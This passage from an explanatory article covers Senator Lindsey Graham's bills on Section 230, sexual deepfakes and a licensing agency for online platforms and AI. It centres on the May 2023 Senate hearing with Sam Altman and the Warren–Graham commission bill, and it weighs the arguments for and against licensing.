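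The bill might also have damaged prosecutions. Courts have generally accepted evidence from companies that scan their users' files for CSAM, because the companies do so voluntarily and the Fourth Amendment restricts only searches by the government. If a law forced companies to search, a defendant could argue that the companies were acting for the state and needed a warrant, and a judge who agreed might exclude the images from the trial. TechFreedom (2020), a think tank that opposed the bill, warned that this would "utterly destroy the current CSAM reporting system".

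The July 2020 rewrite addressed much of this objection, since no company would have had to follow the commission's advice or search for anything. Defence lawyers could still have argued that a company searched only because it feared lawsuits. That argument is harder to win than one based on an explicit legal duty, but prosecutors would have had to answer it in many courts.

### Deepfakes and full repeal

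One of Graham's two later bills would have given victims a new right to sue individuals but left Section 230 unchanged. The other would have repealed Section 230.

The DEFIANCE Act concerns sexual deepfakes, which are realistic images, made with AI or other software, of a real person in sexual situations that never happened. Graham was one of seven senators behind the text that the Senate considered in July 2024 (Congressional Record, 2024). The Senate passed it, but the House did not. On 13 January 2026, the Senate unanimously passed a new version during an uproar over sexual images on Elon Musk's platform X, which has a built-in chatbot called Grok (Bloomberg Government, *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images*, 2026).

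Under the U.S. Senate's *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, a person shown in a sexually explicit deepfake could sue anyone who knowingly disclosed it, or who knowingly asked for and received it. They could also sue anyone who made or kept it intending to disclose it, and in some cases anyone who only made it. The defendant must have known that the person did not consent, or recklessly ignored that possibility. Labelling the image as fake would be no defence. The victim could claim $150,000, or $250,000 if the conduct was linked to sexual assault, stalking or harassment, and would have ten years to sue.

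The bill does not limit any other federal law, so Section 230 would normally still protect a platform if a user posted the image. It is less clear whether it would protect a company whose own AI tool generated the image, since the immunity covers only information that someone else provides. A victim would still have to show that the company acted knowingly.

The bill's narrow scope has helped it win over groups that usually resist internet regulation. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that campaigned against the EARN IT Act, praises the bill's "specificity" in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*. Supporters including the media personality Paris Hilton lobbied for a House vote on 17 November 2026, CBS News reported. The House had not voted by early December, and the bill will lapse unless it does so before this Congress ends in January.

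In December 2020 Graham introduced a bill to end Section 230 at the start of 2023. In 2025 he and Durbin planned a similar bill to end it on 1 January 2027, according to The Decoder's *New bipartisan bill threatens to sunset key internet platform protection law*, and in March Durbin submitted an amendment with that date. The U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), which they introduced on 17 December, would instead repeal Section 230 two years after the bill became law.

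Five Republicans and five Democrats sponsored the bill, for different reasons. *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025), published by Senator Dick Durbin's office, includes their statements. Graham wanted people whom the platforms had harmed "to have their day in court". Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, cited child exploitation and illegal fentanyl sales. Blackburn accused the companies of using the law to "censor conservative voices". Repeal would probably disappoint her, because platforms that could be sued over users' posts would have more reason to remove those posts.

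Blumenthal presented the bill as a threat that would force the companies to "negotiate sensible reforms now". On this view, the two-year delay is essential because it gives Congress and the industry time to agree on a replacement. The threat works only if the companies believe that Congress would let the law expire. It is also greater for small platforms. Meta can pay for years of litigation, but a small forum might have to close after its first serious lawsuit.

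The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, where neither Graham nor Chuck Grassley, the Judiciary chair and a fellow sponsor, could schedule a markup. It was still pending there in late August 2026, after Graham's death, according to PolicyRisk's legislative tracker, *Sunset Section 230 Act*.

A bill from Durbin and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has come closer to achieving what Graham wanted from the EARN IT Act. It would let more victims sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated child sexual abuse. Graham and Blumenthal had removed the recklessness standard from their own bill in 2020. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported in mid-November that the Durbin-Hawley bill was part of a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defence bill, which Congress usually passes.

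## A federal agency to license technology companies and AI

In 2023 Graham proposed licences for AI tools and then, with Elizabeth Warren, for the largest online platforms. Under licensing, a company must have a government permit to operate and can lose it by breaking the rules. These requirements apply before anything has gone wrong, whereas the right to sue helps people only afterward.

Licensing is stricter than voluntary testing and disclosure rules, two other policies often suggested for AI, because it lets a regulator stop a company from operating. With voluntary testing, a company checks its own product and decides whether to release it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, spent more than six months testing its GPT-4 model this way. Under a disclosure rule, a company must publish facts about its product, such as how often it makes mistakes, but can keep selling it however bad those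 facts are. Richard Blumenthal compared such rules to nutrition labels on food.

### The hearing of 16 May 2023

The Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy and technology, chaired by Blumenthal, held a hearing on AI less than six months after ChatGPT's release. Graham took part as the full committee's ranking member. The witnesses were Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded AI companies and become a critic of the industry. Altman raised the idea of licences in his opening statement, before Graham had asked any questions.

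Graham began with the platforms' immunity under Section 230. He described a mother who tells a company three times that its app is being used to bully her child (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). The company promises in its terms of use to prevent bullying, but nobody answers her. The child commits suicide, and the family cannot sue. Graham asked the witnesses whether they agreed that Congress should not let this happen again with AI.

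Montgomery agreed and said IBM wanted legal protection only for companies that had taken reasonable care. Marcus pointed out that a chatbot generates content rather than reproducing it, so Section 230 might not protect the company behind it. Altman said OpenAI was not claiming Section 230 immunity and that AI needed a new approach. When Graham asked whether he could sue OpenAI if its product harmed him, Altman said the question was beyond his legal expertise.

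Graham then listed laws, courts and agencies as three ways to protect consumers. He said nobody can build a nuclear power plant on a whim because a federal commission licenses the plants and governs how companies build them. He asked Altman whether AI tools should also need a licence. "We've been calling for this," Altman replied. Altman was also enthusiastic about a new agency, which Graham said should be "more nimble and smarter than Congress".

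Marcus had already told Dick Durbin that the country probably needed a cabinet-level organisation for AI. He later suggested borrowing from the Food and Drug Administration's approach by requiring companies to show that a product's benefits outweighed its harms before they got a licence.

IBM's Montgomery was the only witness to resist the idea of a new agency. She wanted to build on existing regulators, and when Graham asked whether there should be a new agency, she said, "I don't think so." She was more open to licences, which she thought some AI tools might need. Graham said he could not understand how anyone could do without an agency for "the most transformative technology maybe ever". Montgomery later sounded less opposed. When Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, asked whether she could imagine a need for a specialised agency, she answered, "Oh, absolutely."

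Graham concluded that Congress should "empower an agency that issues a license and can take it away", as the law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) put it. He argued that a company that could lose its whole business would have a reason to do things properly. He also warned that rules would fall short unless they dealt with China. When he asked whether AI could let a drone choose its own target, Altman said, "I think we shouldn't allow that."

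Graham did not specify which AI tools should need a licence. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked Altman, who suggested two possible thresholds. The easier one was based on the computing power used to create a model. Altman preferred one based on what a model could do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. Less capable models would not need a licence, so that start-ups and independent researchers could keep working freely.

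### The Warren–Graham bill

On 27 July 2023, Warren and Graham introduced the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act. In a joint article for The New York Times, they argued that Congress had created agencies for new industries before, from railways to nuclear power. In *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency For AI and Other Digital Things*, Lenhart (2023) called the 158-page bill the first outline of the kind of agency that Altman and Marcus had discussed.

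The bill would have created an independent, bipartisan commission to regulate competition, privacy, transparency and national security on online platforms. The commission would have enforced the law alongside the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department. Its Office of Licensing for Dominant Platforms would have licensed services above set thresholds of monthly users and annual sales. Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Twitter and YouTube would have needed licences, according to the Milken Institute, a think tank.

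A platform would have needed a licence once it met the definition. Every year after that, the company's chief executive, chief financial officer and chief information officer would have jointly certified that it was following the rest of the law. The office could have revoked the licence for "repeated, egregious, and illegal misconduct" that had harmed people, but only if the company had not taken steps to address it.

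*Warren, Graham Unveil Bipartisan Bill to Rein in Big Tech* (2023), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, lists the main requirements the executives would have had to certify. Platforms would have had to let users appeal when a company broke its own terms of service, for example by leaving up child sexual abuse material. The bill would have barred them from favouring their own products over competitors' or making users give up the right to join a class action. It would also have barred Amazon from both running its marketplace and selling goods there. Each dominant platform would have needed American owners or a US subsidiary.

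Graham called the commission "the first step in a long journey". His statement at the launch was about bullied children, human trafficking and the exploitation of minors. Neither the statement nor his office's one-page summary, *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023*, mentions AI.

The bill would have amended the Clayton Act, an antitrust law, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (2023) shows no other action and no sponsors besides Warren and Graham. As the committee's ranking member, Graham could not schedule a markup. Most of the groups that endorsed the bill were progressive or antitrust organisations, such as Public Citizen and the Open Markets Institute, which were unlikely to win over many Republicans. The bill died when the Congress ended in January 2025.

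### Which AI companies would have needed a licence

The bill would probably have required a licence for a very large company's public chatbot if the chatbot had enough users and sales. Its definition of a platform includes digital services that let users make "queries that access or display a large volume of information". Lenhart thought this would probably cover generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images or other content. The definition also names digital assistants, so it could cover a chatbot even if the company objected that chatbots write answers instead of displaying stored information.

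The licence would have regulated a company's business practices more than its model. The company might have had to tell users when it blocked a prompt. The commission might have stopped Google from giving apps that use its language model a speed advantage on its Android operating system. But a company would not have had to publish details of its training data or get a new licence to replace its model with a more dangerous one.

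A laboratory with thirty employees and few customers would have fallen below the thresholds and needed no licence, even if its model could help someone design a dangerous virus. It would still have owed its users a duty of care, because the bill's privacy rules applied to businesses of any size. Lenhart found that it was unclear whether even those rules would apply if the laboratory were a non-profit.

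Altman's preferred threshold would have given almost the opposite results.

| Example | Warren–Graham bill | Altman's capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A very large company's chatbot with modest abilities | Licence probably needed | No licence |
| A small laboratory's model that could help create a biological weapon | No licence | Licence needed |
| A highly capable model that a company uses only internally | Probably no licence | Licence needed |

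Under the bill, platforms would have needed a licence because of their size rather than the danger of their models, so it was only partly an AI licensing proposal. It also differed from Graham's nuclear example, because a power company needs permission before it builds a reactor, whereas a platform would have needed a licence only after it had become very large.

### The argument over licensing

Graham argued for an agency on the grounds that Congress is too slow to regulate such a fast-changing technology and that the possible harms are too serious to ignore. He also argued that other dangerous industries already need licences, and that a company that can lose its licence has a strong incentive to act responsibly.

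Other senators shared his view of Congress. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, said it was impossible for Congress to keep up, and Durbin said the Senate's purpose was to slow things down. Montgomery worried that the search for a new agency would delay action when existing regulators already had authority over AI in their own fields. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, replied that those regulators lacked money and many of the legal powers they needed. Congress could have strengthened them first and created a new agency later, roughly as Booker proposed. Either course would have required action by Congress, whose slowness was the reason for wanting an agency.

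Licensing is not necessarily the right remedy for the harms, however serious they are. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, noted that Congress could require labels on AI-generated images without "an entire licensing scheme". Altman agreed, and said he wanted licences because of the much more powerful systems that companies might build later, not because of what models could do in 2023.

A bill based on size has difficulty accounting for the danger from a biological weapon, because a single user could build one. The number of users is a reasonable measure of how far abuse or false information can spread, and Marcus was particularly worried about companies releasing products to 100 million people without outside review. The Milken Institute notes that the European Union based its AI rules on risk, with stricter requirements for riskier uses whatever the size of the company.

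Graham's comparisons with other industries also have limits. A nuclear regulator oversees one kind of facility, while platforms and AI are used in almost every part of the economy. Lenhart, who was undecided about licensing, thought that assessing their risks would take expertise from across the federal government. Graham also compared AI to a ladder, whose maker must meet safety standards and can be sued if the ladder fails. But ladder makers don't need a licence, so the example supports standards and liability better than licensing.

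Blumenthal supported regulation but doubted that a new agency would be enough. He had been Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years, and he told the witnesses that if regulators lacked money and scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around 'em." The problem is especially serious for an agency that must decide whether a new model is safe, because it needs people who understand the model about as well as its developers do, and the companies want to hire the same people.

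Josh Hawley expected the industry to capture the agency, saying this had usually happened to agencies over the past hundred years. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. Graham had spent years arguing for a right to sue, but he also wanted an agency. Marcus gave a good reason for having both, saying that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps on AI.

Marcus's worry about capture was that regulation might achieve little except to impose costs that only the largest companies could afford. Altman's enthusiasm for licences invites this suspicion, since OpenAI was already a leader in the field, though he asked Congress to put the burden on OpenAI and Google instead of on start-ups. At another hearing that September, Microsoft's Brad Smith said the government should license developers to sell certain models only after someone had certified the models as safe.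 According to Tiber Creek Group (2023), he added that licences should not be so hard to get that only a few major companies could have them.

The Warren–Graham bill met this objection by exempting small companies from licensing, but that also exempts a small laboratory with a dangerous model. A threshold based on capability would include the laboratory, but its larger competitors could bear the burden of licensing more easily. Any AI licensing law has to accept some of one problem to reduce the other, and Graham's bill gave priority to protecting competition.

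It is also uncertain how much the threat of losing a licence would have changed the largest companies' behaviour. Closing YouTube or Amazon's marketplace would hurt millions of people who had done nothing wrong, including small businesses that sell on Amazon, so a regulator would hesitate to do it, and the companies would know that. The threat would have been most credible against a platform that people could easily replace. For the others, the bill's ordinary enforcement powers would probably have mattered more.

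### From a federal agency to national standards

By 2025 much of the debate in Congress was about whether states should be able to regulate AI at all. President Trump's tax package, which Graham managed in the Senate as Budget chair, at one stage included a ban on enforcing state AI laws. The House version would have lasted ten years. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Graham voted to remove it, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

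Nearly every senator voted against the ban, so the vote is weak evidence of what any one of them wanted instead. Marsha Blackburn, who led the opposition, wrote in The Daily Signal's *Why America Needs One Rulebook for AI* that the ban would have eliminated state protections with no federal law to replace them. A senator could agree with her and still want Congress to pass national rules.

In a late 2025 interview with Paul Gigot, The Wall Street Journal's editorial page editor, Graham said Congress would need to set "national standards" for AI, or else "you'll drive everybody crazy". Trump's executive order that December also called on Congress to pass federal standards, so the two men were closer than Raw Story's *'You'll drive everybody crazy!' Trump ally undercuts him on key regulation issue* suggested when it presented Graham's remarks as a break with Trump.

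The Journal's caption for the interview describes Graham as wanting guardrails "without stifling innovation" and does not mention a licence. National standards could come with or without a licensing agency. *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, for example, describes her March 2026 draft bill for a single national rulebook, which starts with a duty of care to protect children. It is therefore unclear from the interview whether Graham still wanted the agency he had proposed in 2023.

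Congress had not created a licensing agency for AI by the autumn of 2026. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026), and McDaniel found lawmakers more willing to regulate than before (*Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026). Technology executives were asking for regulation too. But there was no consensus on what to pass, and Trump remained opposed, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, writes in *AI doesn’t need a regulator. It needs a referee* (2026) that the Trump administration had earlier suggested vetting models and blocking the release of unsafe ones, but quickly retreated. Trump's June executive order called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement, although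 an October analysis in Lawfare argued that the government was by then running a licensing system in practice.
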